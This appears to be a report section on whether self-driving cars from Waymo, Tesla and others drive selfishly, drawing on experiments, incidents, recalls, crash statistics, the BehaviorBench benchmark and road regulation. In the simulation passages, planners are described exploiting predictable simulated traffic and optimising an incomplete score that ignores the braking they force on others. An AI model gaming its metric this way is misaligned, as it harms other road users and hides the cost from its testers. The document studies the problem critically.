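The scores in the crossing game make collisions far too cheap. Ignoring the cost of changing speed, a pedestrian who yields gets 50 points, one who crosses first gets 100, and one who is hit gets −150. Trying to go first therefore raises the expected score as long as the chance of being hit, *p*, satisfies

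$$100(1-p) - 150p > 50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.2$$

Such games can show how people respond to a partner's behaviour when the stakes are small, but their collision rates do not carry over to roads. A sensible pedestrian would not accept a one-in-five chance of being run over to save a few seconds. In the robot-car experiment, manual drivers who could not send messages crashed in about a tenth of their rounds.

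Even the direction of an effect can depend on the setting. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, repeated the robot-car game with 240 people, half of them driving physical robots and half driving virtual cars. Automatic steering again eliminated turn-taking in every condition. Without it, the results differed:

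| Manual driving | Virtual cars | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, no messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes, with messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Turn-taking, no messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Turn-taking, with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

Replacing virtual cars with palm-sized robots reduced turn-taking when players could not communicate and increased it when they could. All the players were safe at home, so their behaviour could change again in real cars. Driving simulators have a related problem when used to study comfort. The one Basu and colleagues used did not move, so passengers never felt the braking they were judging.

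Small experiments also cannot measure rare events. Each agent in the crossing game played 432 games with people. Even if an agent had never collided, its true collision rate could still plausibly have been as high as one in 144 games. The researchers arranged a conflict in every game, so their results do not show how often a car would encounter a conflict on an ordinary journey.

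## Evidence from cars on public roads

Robotaxis on public roads encounter far more people than any experiment could recruit, and their conflicts with other road users aren't staged. But outsiders can see only what the car did, not the cost scores that led to it. This makes it much easier to show that a car drove aggressively than to show why.

### From hesitant to "confidently assertive"

For years Waymo's cars had a reputation for being too cautious. In the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) recalls that a Waymo reaching a stop sign at the same time as another driver would let that driver go first. One regular passenger in San Francisco, who avoided taking Waymos downtown, got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, which is a mild example of the freezing robot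 problem.

During 2025, people in the city began to describe a change in how the cars drove. A driver behind two Waymos in a two-lane tunnel saw both change lanes at once, which she had never seen anyone do there. A man on a crosswalk had just cleared the front of a waiting Waymo when it began to accelerate. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling. The passenger who had avoided downtown trips now takes them, though she says the cars sometimes pass closer to other vehicles than a human driver would.

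The evidence for rolling stops is weaker. One resident told Bindley that a friend had described a Waymo slowing at an intersection without stopping. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed to Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this "was really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco" because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. His example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Traffic rules forbid both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic. A person would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. Bindley later told NPR, in *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, that Waymo had been clear it did not intend its cars to bend the rules.

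Ludwick's reason involves other people's interests as well as the company's. A car that waits behind a truck holds up everyone behind it, so even a cost function that counted their delay could favour going around. The reason does not apply to everything the witnesses saw, since jumping the queue at a four-way stop delays whoever was next. The man on the crosswalk is a harder case, because the car did not delay him. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second needs another five seconds to cross two more lanes, and a car that starts as soon as its own path is clear saves most of that time. The harm to the pedestrian is fright, and its severity depends on distances and speeds that nobody measured.

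These are anecdotes from a handful of people, and a growing fleet gives people more chances to see odd driving. The company's confirmation is stronger evidence. It establishes that Waymo deliberately moved its driving style in this direction, but not how. Engineers could have raised the penalty for delay, trained on bolder human driving, or relaxed a rule. They could also have improved the car's predictions of who would make room. In theory, better predictions alone can make a selfish planner bolder without any change to its cost function.

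### Tesla's rolling stops and speed profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles because a test version of FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). According to Tesla's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the feature worked only on roads with speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less and when the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature and switched it off with a software update.

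Tesla had written the exception into the software, so a theory of optimisation isn't needed to explain this behaviour. It was illegal and put anyone the cameras missed at risk, but it was barely aggressive in the sense of gaining time at other people's expense, because it was supposed to happen only when there was nobody to inconvenience.

The "Mad Max" profile of October 2025 is a clearer case of a driving style that disadvantages other people. In its release notes, Tesla promised higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than with its "Hurry" profile. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, reported that Tesla had reposted a social media message that described the mode weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace, all while still being super smooth" and recommended it to people running late. After other posts suggested that cars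 in this mode could exceed speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information.

The progress and comfort terms of a selfish cost function reward fast, smooth driving. A fan's message shows which qualities Tesla thought worth advertising, though it isn't reliable evidence of how Tesla's software works. A car that changes lanes more often pulls in ahead of more drivers, and how much they mind depends on the gaps it leaves. The profile also lets the person in the car choose the setting, and that person gains from a pushier one whatever everyone else picks.

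### NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025, before Tesla promoted Mad Max, so the reports that prompted the investigation are not evidence about that profile. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

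The most common reports fall into two groups. In the first, cars went through red lights. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that did not stay stopped, did not stop fully or misread the signal. It also had six company reports of cars that entered a junction on red and crashed, and four of those crashes injured someone. In the second group, cars moved into lanes meant for oncoming traffic, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road.

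Dividing 58 reports by 2.88 million vehicles does not give a violation rate, because not every car with FSD uses it and many violations go unreported. In a December letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for the missing denominator, the miles driven each month with FSD engaged. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 company reports, 80 in all.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla got a five-week extension and then a second one, which moved the deadline for crash data such as video to 9 March. On 4 March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its relevant software changes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, grants another partial extension. This is the last known official step, and the case appears to still be a preliminary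 evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation.

News coverage can make this FSD investigation look further along than it is, because in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a different one to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. Electrek reported that the upgraded investigation concerns crashes in poor visibility. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

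*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's own data showed its driver assistance was engaged in a fatal crash in New Jersey. In October 2026 NHTSA began assessing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts that fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists four reports, none involving a crash. In both cases the software might have missed a sign, or read it correctly and still driven too fast.

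### School buses, closed lanes and a police line

Waymo's recalls have mostly involved situations where a special traffic rule overrides an ordinary one. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 cars because its software could let them drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, including some after Waymo updated the software.

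Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026, according to Dent (2026) in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Even after the recall, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

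The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across all the lanes, or stop in them, to hold traffic back while a hazard is cleared. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video of the encounter. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back into line. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the Waymo briefly drove on the shoulder.

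On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in California once earlier in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

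On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. As a remedy, Rivers says, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, because cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to.

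### Misjudged incentives or misread scenes

One way to sort these cases is by whether the car would have done the same thing if its software had interpreted the scene correctly. If it would have, the fault lies in the planner's objective; otherwise it lies in perception or in how the software interpreted what it perceived. The public evidence is stronger for some answers than for others.

| Behaviour | Likelier source | Main reason |
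|---|---|---|
| Waymo's bolder city driving | Incentives | Waymo confirmed the aim |
| Tesla's rolling stops | Incentives | The feature applied to stops the software had recognised |
| Tesla's Mad Max profile | Incentives | Tesla offered speed and lane changes as its purpose |
| Tesla cars at red lights | Recognition, at least in part | Several incidents happened at one junction |
| Waymo cars in closed lanes and at hand-directed junctions | Recognition | The cars missed temporary instructions that override the usual ones |
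| Waymo cars passing school buses | Probably recognition | The cars broke a rule tied to one kind of vehicle |
| Waymo car at the traffic break | Both | The car misread the police line and then tried to get past it |

Several of the incidents in which Teslas ran red lights happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software misread those particular signals or had the wrong map. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A planner that penalised waiting too heavily could also explain why, as NHTSA notes, at least some of the cars came to a complete stop before they went, but such a planner would be expected to run long red lights all over the country. A fault specific to the Joppa junction does not explain the reports from elsewhere.

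The traffic break involves both sources. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police holding back traffic create a temporary rule that appears on no sign, and that other drivers follow it because they understand what the police want. The Waymo seems to have treated the line of stopped vehicles as an obstruction to get around, as it would a delivery truck. A more timid car might have made the same mistake but stayed in the queue.

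Making a planner more assertive can lead it to act on mistakes that it would previously have waited out. Suppose a planner puts a 95% chance on the lane being blocked by something ordinary and a 5% chance on police holding traffic. Going around has a cost of 0 if the blockage is ordinary and 100 if it is a police line, so the expected cost is 5. If waiting has a cost of 4, the car stays put. If the company raises the cost of waiting to 8 so that its cars stop getting stuck behind trucks, the car goes around, even though its perception is no worse. Nobody has shown that Waymo's push for assertiveness contributed to the incident on Interstate 280, but such a side effect is plausible, and a test made up only of delivery trucks would not reveal it.

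### Crash rates

Waymo still reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. In December 2025 the company told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million driverless miles and had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. By September 2026, according to Rivers, it was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes. These percentages need a margin of error because serious crashes are rare even among human drivers.

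In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crash rates with human benchmarks for the same places and types of road. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than the benchmark.

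Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found two bodily-injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, 92% fewer than the 26 expected for human drivers. The advantage over human drivers is well established, but its size is uncertain because the count is so small. The usual 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction could lie anywhere from about 72% to 99%, even if the figure for human drivers were exact.

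Waymo employees helped write both studies, and the company supplies its own mileage figures. Outsiders can check the crash data more easily, because Kusano and colleagues took it from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which publishes them.

The intersection result is evidence against one form of selfish driving, in which the planner takes gaps by relying on other drivers to brake. A car that did this would sometimes meet a driver who did not brake, and many of the resulting crashes would happen at intersections. But the data end in January 2025, before the incidents at the tunnel, the crosswalk and the four-way stop. The newer company figures extend past the change in driving style and show no sign of a surge in serious crashes, but they also cover more cities and a larger fleet, so they are a poor before-and-after comparison.

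Tesla's statistics are much less useful here. A person supervises FSD and can take over before a crash, so a low crash rate would reflect the driver as well as the software. In a June letter to NHTSA that drew on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) said Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics".

### Burdens that crash rates miss

Crash counts include only the collisions that nobody managed to prevent. If a driver brakes hard and avoids hitting a car that has cut in, the count doesn't change. The better people are at making room, the less of the burden on them shows up in the count.

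Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet has 80 injury crashes over 100 million miles and forces another driver to brake hard once every 100 miles. If one in a million of these hard stops ends in an injury, forced braking accounts for one of the 80 crashes. Now suppose a software update makes the cars more aggressive, so that other drivers have to brake hard five times as often. The fleet then has 84 crashes instead of 80. A total of that size varies by about 18 either way by chance, so the increase would not be noticeable in the crash rate.

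A self-driving car can have a lower crash rate than the average human driver and still be aggressive. The human average includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, so a car that can't be drunk or distracted by a phone could beat it comfortably even if it cut in whenever sober drivers could be relied on to make room. Crash rates also don't measure the delay caused by Waymo's older, more deferential cars, which annoyed drivers who got stuck behind them.

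The witnesses in San Francisco had only their own impressions. Measuring the burden on other drivers would require different data, such as how hard the vehicle behind brakes after a robotaxi merges, compared with when a human driver merges in the same place. Robotaxis' sensors already track the vehicles around them.

### Chosen or emergent

There is no confirmed public case of a selfish planner learning by itself to exploit drivers who make room. This is only weak evidence that it never happens on the road, because outsiders would struggle to recognise it. They cannot inspect the cost functions, and a single software update could bring new weights, a better predictor and further training, whose effects could look the same to other drivers.

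In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA requests records that would help distinguish perception errors from problems with the objective. For each reported crash, it asks for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the software classified the traffic signals, whether that conflicted with its map, and what the car planned to do. If the software had classified a red light as green, the fault would lie in perception. If it had classified the light correctly but the car still planned to go, the objective would be the more likely cause. Even then, the log would not show why going had scored better than waiting, and a single neural network like Tesla's may have no written formula to check.

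Aggressive driving can also result from both deliberate decisions and training, in either order. A company may ask for more assertive cars and let training determine the manoeuvres, so that a car accelerates just behind a pedestrian without anyone having decided that it should. Or training may produce a pushier version that finishes trips faster with no more crashes, and engineers who never asked for pushier driving may release it because every number they track has improved.

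## Interaction tests before release and in regulation

An interaction test needs a planner, other road users for it to interact with, and a score. A poor choice of road users or score can hide aggressive driving, so a company may not notice before release that a new version of its software is pushier than the last.

### Who plays the other drivers

Developers can test a planner cheaply and safely in simulation, then in a real car on a closed track, and finally on public roads with a person ready to take over. The difference that matters most for detecting aggression is how the other road users behave in each test.

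| Method | How other road users behave | What it misses about aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | They repeat recorded movements | How hard anyone would have braked |
| Simple reactive traffic, such as the IDM | They brake for whatever is ahead | Drivers who do not make room |
| Learned traffic | They imitate recorded drivers | Reactions to manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings |
| Track test | They follow a script | Surprise, annoyance and misjudgement |
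| Supervised road driving | They react as they like | What would have happened if the safety driver had not stepped in |

Simulated cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) always make room, so a planner benefits from pushing in. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that a planner trained in such traffic can learn to exploit its regularities instead of learning skills that work with other drivers.

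Simulated traffic is more lifelike when it is learned from recordings of real driving. One such model, SMART, learned from recordings made by Waymo vehicles and chooses each vehicle's movement half a second at a time. On a standard measure of realism, real recordings score 0.80, SMART 0.74, the IDM 0.67 and a simple self-play driver 0.64. But SMART learned mostly from people reacting to other people. If a new planner merges into smaller gaps than almost anyone in the recordings, the model has few examples of how the driver behind would respond.

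A track test uses real tyres and brakes, and testers can repeat the same merge until they have measured it precisely. The vehicle behind is usually a soft dummy or is driven by a professional who expects the merge, so it does not react as it would with a distracted commuter at the wheel.

Only road driving exposes the car to people who have not agreed to take part. British trials on public roads require a safety driver who is "ready, able and willing" to resume control, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). If the safety driver takes over halfway through a tight merge, nobody finds out what the driver behind would have done. If the car completes the merge, the safety driver is looking ahead and may not notice hard braking behind, so the company has to check the sensor data for it.

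### BehaviorBench

A planner's score can depend heavily on which of these road users it meets. BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026, puts planners into 1,000 crowded scenes from Waymo recordings, including merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The planner controls one vehicle, and one of eight kinds of traffic controls the rest. These are some of the average scores out of 100:

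| Tested planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Replayed humans | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59 | 45 | 47 | 37 | 40 |
| Rule-based | 29 | 24 | 30 | 21 | 8 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 34 | 28 | 37 | 38 | 10 |
| Rule-based and self-play combined | 74 | 57 | 63 | 52 | 39 |

The self-play planner performed best and had its fewest at-fault collisions in traffic like its training partners. It had the most among replayed human drivers. More training did not fix this. Over 100 billion steps, the planner almost never caused a collision among other self-play agents, but its at-fault collision rate in Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic stayed about ten times as high.

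Replay seems to favour a planner that moves like the recorded driver, because the other vehicles were reacting to that driver. This may be why the imitation planner matched the self-play planner in replay, though it did much worse everywhere else.

Assertive planners have an advantage in cautious traffic. The self-play planner scored about twice as much as the rule-based one in IDM traffic, but nearly five times as much among cautious drivers, where the rule-based planner often got stuck behind vehicles that were giving way. Part of the gap comes from the rule-based planner's inability to change lanes rather than from a difference in assertiveness.

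The score for each scene is

$$\text{score} = (1-F)(1-O)\,G\,(0.2\,C + 0.5\,A + 0.3\,M)$$

*F* is 1 if the car causes a collision, *O* is 1 if it leaves the road, and *G* is 1 if it reaches its goal. Otherwise each is 0. The other three scores range from 0 to 1 and measure the car's comfort, how well it lines up with its lane, and how close it stays to its middle. The comfort score covers only the tested car's ride.

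Of the two earlier merges at 10 metres per second, one gave the driver behind 16 metres of space and the other gave 9. If the car scores 1 for comfort, 1 for alignment and 0.8 for staying central, both merges get 94 points, even though the first barely slows the other driver and the second makes them brake at 2.4 metres per second squared. The car would still get 94 if they had to brake at 6. If it waited politely and ran out of time, it would get 0.

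This score penalises missing the goal and causing a crash equally. A planner tuned to maximise it would accept up to a 10% chance of an at-fault collision to avoid a 10% chance of being late.

The rules for assigning fault are more careful than those in some other tests. When a vehicle hits the tested car from behind, the tested car is at fault if it was changing lanes, defined as straddling two lanes and drifting sideways. Once it has straightened up, the driver behind is at fault. Any collision before the goal ends the run and brings the score to zero, even if the tested car was not at fault. Reaching the goal also ends the run, so a pile-up one second later would not count.

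BehaviorBench already includes some of the measurements that the score lacks. Distelzweig and colleagues counted how often the recorded driver came within three seconds of a collision and how many other vehicles' paths crossed the driver's, but they used these counts to choose difficult scenes, not to grade the planners. The benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so it can't test whether a car waits its turn at them. Its pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths, so they don't react when a car nearly hits them.

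An incomplete test score is more harmful when a planner uses it as its objective. The combined planner in the table follows the rule-based planner until none of that planner's 15 options is acceptable. It then simulates each of the self-play planner's preferred actions for one second and picks the one that scores highest under the benchmark's formula. The formula has no term for other drivers' braking, so this final choice doesn't take it into account. The combined planner had the best result in four of the five kinds of traffic shown.

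### Measuring the burden on others

A better score would compare what happened to each other road user with what would have happened in a reference case:

$$\text{imposed braking} = b_{\text{test}} - b_{\text{ref}} \qquad\qquad \text{imposed delay} = T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{ref}}$$

Here *b* is the hardest that the person brakes and *T* is the time when they pass a fixed point further along the road. In simulation, the reference could be the same scene without the tested car, or with a human driver in its place. Comparison with the scene without the car measures all the burden the car creates, while comparison with a human driver measures only what it adds to ordinary driving. A car that cuts in as tightly as local drivers do would therefore show no added burden in the second comparison.

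In both merges, the IDM driver behind eventually settles about 18 metres from the merged car, which means dropping back 9 metres after the tight merge and 2 metres after the wider one. If the driver would otherwise have continued at 10 metres per second, the delays are 0.9 and 0.2 seconds. The imposed braking is 2.4 metres per second squared in the tight merge and 0.2 in the wider one. Braking differs between the merges by a larger factor than delay does, but delay adds up along a queue.

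These measures need a rule about priority, or they would penalise a car for making someone stop at a red light. Simulated tests also need traffic that reacts as people do.

The great advantage of interaction tests is that they count common events. Suppose human drivers make someone brake hard once every 100 miles, and a new planner does so twice as often. In 1,000 miles, testers would expect 10 events from human drivers and 20 from the planner. If they rejected any planner with 16 or more, they would have about an 84% chance of catching this one and about a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting one that matched human drivers. At a rate of 80 injury crashes per 100 million miles, testers would need 12.5 million miles to detect a doubling just as reliably.

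The British government has decided against a numerical safety target, partly because small pilots would not produce enough data. Its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), considered targets such as a percentage reduction in collisions. That reasoning is sound for collisions but much weaker for hard braking, which happens more often. The consultation also cites the lack of a reliable human benchmark. This problem still applies to hard braking, because somebody would have to measure how often human drivers cut in on each other on the same streets.

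### What companies must show

Most of the world's large car markets require approval before sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts the European Union, where authorities test and approve vehicles first, with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

| Rules | Standing in December 2026 | What the company must show | Who checks |
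|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Most of it due in late 2027 | The car can drive itself safely and legally | Vehicle Certification Agency |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | The car can keep its lane on motorways and cope when others cut in | National approval authority or its test body |
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 | The car poses no unreasonable risk | National approval authority or its test body |
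| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | The car poses no unreasonable risk | National approval authority or its test body |
| California's permit rules | In force | The company has tested the car and is satisfied that it is safe | Department of Motor Vehicles, mostly on paper |
| US federal law | In force | The car meets general vehicle standards | The company, with NHTSA able to act afterwards |

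The British Act requires self-driving cars to drive at least as well as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher bar than the average driver. The government proposes to define this standard in terms of behaviour, using ten draft principles. The Vehicle Certification Agency and the body that runs Britain's driving tests have adapted the framework that driving examiners use and intend to apply it to self-driving cars. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. In the meantime, companies can apply to run driverless pilots but must submit much of the same evidence.

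UN Regulation 185 is the new international rule for cars that do all the driving. The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026 (UN News, 2026), but it is not yet law. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and more than a fifth of them must do so to block the regulation. The forum also produced a parallel text for countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States.

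Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. The company also needs an audited system for managing safety and must keep monitoring its cars after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a record of the drafting, explains that the drafters preferred this approach to strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The company does most of the testing. Authorities judge whether its simulations are credible and can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

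The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines performance tests with similar documents. It defines unreasonable risk as more risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. That is arguably a lower bar than the British one, since it does not require the manual driver to be careful. The EU also limits most models of fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year. It decided to lift the limit for automated valet parking first, for reasons given in legislation reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law.

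### When making someone brake counts

UN Regulation 157 contains the best-known test of an interaction, but the automated car is on the receiving end. Another vehicle cuts in ahead, travelling more slowly, and the car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision satisfies

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where *v*_rel is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 is the braking expected of the car. At a closing speed of 10, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. For higher speeds, the regulation also describes a model of a competent and careful driver, who needs 0.4 seconds to see the danger and another 0.75 to start braking. A car could pass these tests perfectly and still cut in on everyone else.

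A later amendment, which lets these systems change lanes, does protect the driver behind. The car may not start a lane change if it would force a vehicle approaching in the target lane to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to keep a safe distance. This limits imposed braking directly, but not strictly, since even the nine-metre merge caused braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared.

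The best-documented provision on ordinary merging in UN Regulation 185 sets no numerical limit. It says that the car must not unreasonably disrupt traffic. In April 2026 Britain proposed guidance on what that means. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car joining from a slip road or waiting to turn may make other people adjust their speed without breaking the rule. Without some such allowance, automated cars could not join a busy motorway. The company still has to argue how much adjustment is acceptable, and the authority decides.

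Britain's domestic standard could be stricter. The first of its draft principles is that self-driving cars should follow the Highway Code, which tells drivers changing lanes to make sure they will not force anyone else to change course or speed. Read literally, that rule would forbid even the merge that left 16 metres. Other draft principles require predictable driving and consideration for pedestrians and cyclists. Driving examiners already judge whether a learner has pushed in or hesitated too long, so they may well apply these principles sensibly. But two examiners could disagree about the same merge.

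The European regulation treats choosing a gap and overtaking as part of the driving task, so the assessment covers more than crashes. Its early drafts covered the space in front of the car in more detail than the space behind it. A passage quoted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) requires the car to keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead and to restore that distance after someone cuts in. ETSC, a European road safety council, welcomed a requirement for the car to anticipate what others will do, but objected that the draft rules did not explicitly test for it.

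American authorities can also act before anyone gets hurt. California can restrict or suspend a company's permit if it considers the company's cars unsafe, and it barred Waymo from freeways after incidents involving closed lanes and a police line, not a crash. Since July 2026, the state's police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, and Tesla recalled its rolling-stop feature although it knew of no crashes the feature had caused.

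A car that holds up a junction, or jumps the queue at a four-way stop without endangering anyone, is hard to describe as a safety defect. A tight merge falls somewhere between delay and clear danger, and NHTSA would need evidence that it creates danger. The agency's routine reports are unlikely to provide that evidence because they cover crashes, and in 2026 NHTSA moved to streamline them further. Operators of self-driving pilots in Britain must report traffic infractions as well as collisions, with a first notice within 24 hours, but this requirement doesn't cover a legal merge that makes someone brake.

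### Updates that change how a car drives

A company can make thousands of cars more assertive overnight. Whether it needs permission depends on where they are.

Under the UN and EU systems, an approval covers the software as well as the vehicle. The European regulation requires an identification number for the software that affects the approved characteristics, and UN Regulation 156 requires companies to check whether an update changes those characteristics. If it does, the company has to return to the approval authority. Letting the car drive at higher speeds would clearly be such a change, but fixing a map error normally would not.

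It is harder to tell whether a change of driving style requires a new assessment. Suppose a company halves the weight on clearance, so that its cars merge more tightly, and its simulations show no increase in collisions. If the original safety case included figures for how much the cars make other road users brake, the update makes those figures out of date and the company has to reopen the case. If the safety case dealt only with collisions, the company can argue that nothing relevant has changed. Anything the authority leaves out of the first assessment is therefore likely to be left out of later ones too.

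British pilot schemes follow the same UN rules on updates, and the special order that permits each scheme can add further conditions. The government decided against a separate safety principle for software updates because it expects to handle them through conditions on each authorisation. Those conditions could require notice of a change in driving style, but the rules for full authorisation are still unfinished.

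In California, a company needs new permission to operate its driverless cars on more roads or in more conditions, but not for each new version of the software within those limits. Federal law requires no advance approval, so Waymo could make its cars "confidently assertive" without asking NHTSA.

The same freedom lets companies fix problems quickly. As Hogan notes, Waymo's November recall was a software update, so the cars stayed in service. Requiring approval for every update would delay such fixes as well as the changes that cause problems. A narrower rule might require new interaction tests only when a company's own results show that other drivers are braking harder.

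The United States is unlikely to adopt the UN approach soon. NHTSA invited comments on the global text in January 2026, but Sidley says the country "almost certainly will not" write it into law. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated cars and replace differing state rules, which could limit California's powers.

### Testing behaviour or inspecting objectives

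Regulators could look for aggression in what a car does, or in the formula that makes it do it.

Behaviour is worth testing because it is what affects other road users. A missing cost, a bad forecast or a misread sign can each force another driver to brake hard, and a behavioural test can catch all three. The same test works on any kind of planner, whether it uses a hand-written cost function or a single neural network, which matters because regulators do not want to dictate the technology. Under UN guidance drafted in 2026, companies may compare their cars with a model driver or with a list of good behaviours. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters presumed neither approach to be better.

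But a test covers only a little driving. If a car makes someone brake hard once every 100 miles on average, an examiner who rides in it for 20 miles has about an 18% chance of seeing it happen. Simulation can cover far more miles, but BehaviorBench shows that the result depends heavily on the simulated traffic. A company that knows which traffic model the authority uses can tune its planner to that model, deliberately or not.

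A behavioural test can also make cars behave worse. If examiners fail cars for hesitating but can't see the driver behind, companies will make their cars hesitate less. One respondent to the British consultation raised the opposite danger, that an over-cautious automated car might provoke the people around it to drive more aggressively.

Inspecting the objective can reveal a harmful incentive before anyone is hurt. Knox and colleagues found, without testing a car, that seven of nine reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked. It is just as easy to spot a missing term for other drivers' braking or a weight that has doubled since the last version. Inspection can also cover situations that no tester thought to stage.

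The weakness of inspecting cost functions is that they only partly explain how a car behaves. The selfish car in the merging example waited or cut in depending on its forecast, so an inspector would have to reapprove its cost function whenever its predictions improved. Some planners also have a separate safety check, and others have no written cost function at all.

Companies will also resist disclosure because their objectives are valuable to competitors. Regulators already have some access. On the EU's application form, companies outline the software, its planning performance and how they determined the system's logic, so an authority could reasonably ask what the planner rewards. But Britain left explainability out of its draft principles, saying it would fit better in other parts of the framework.

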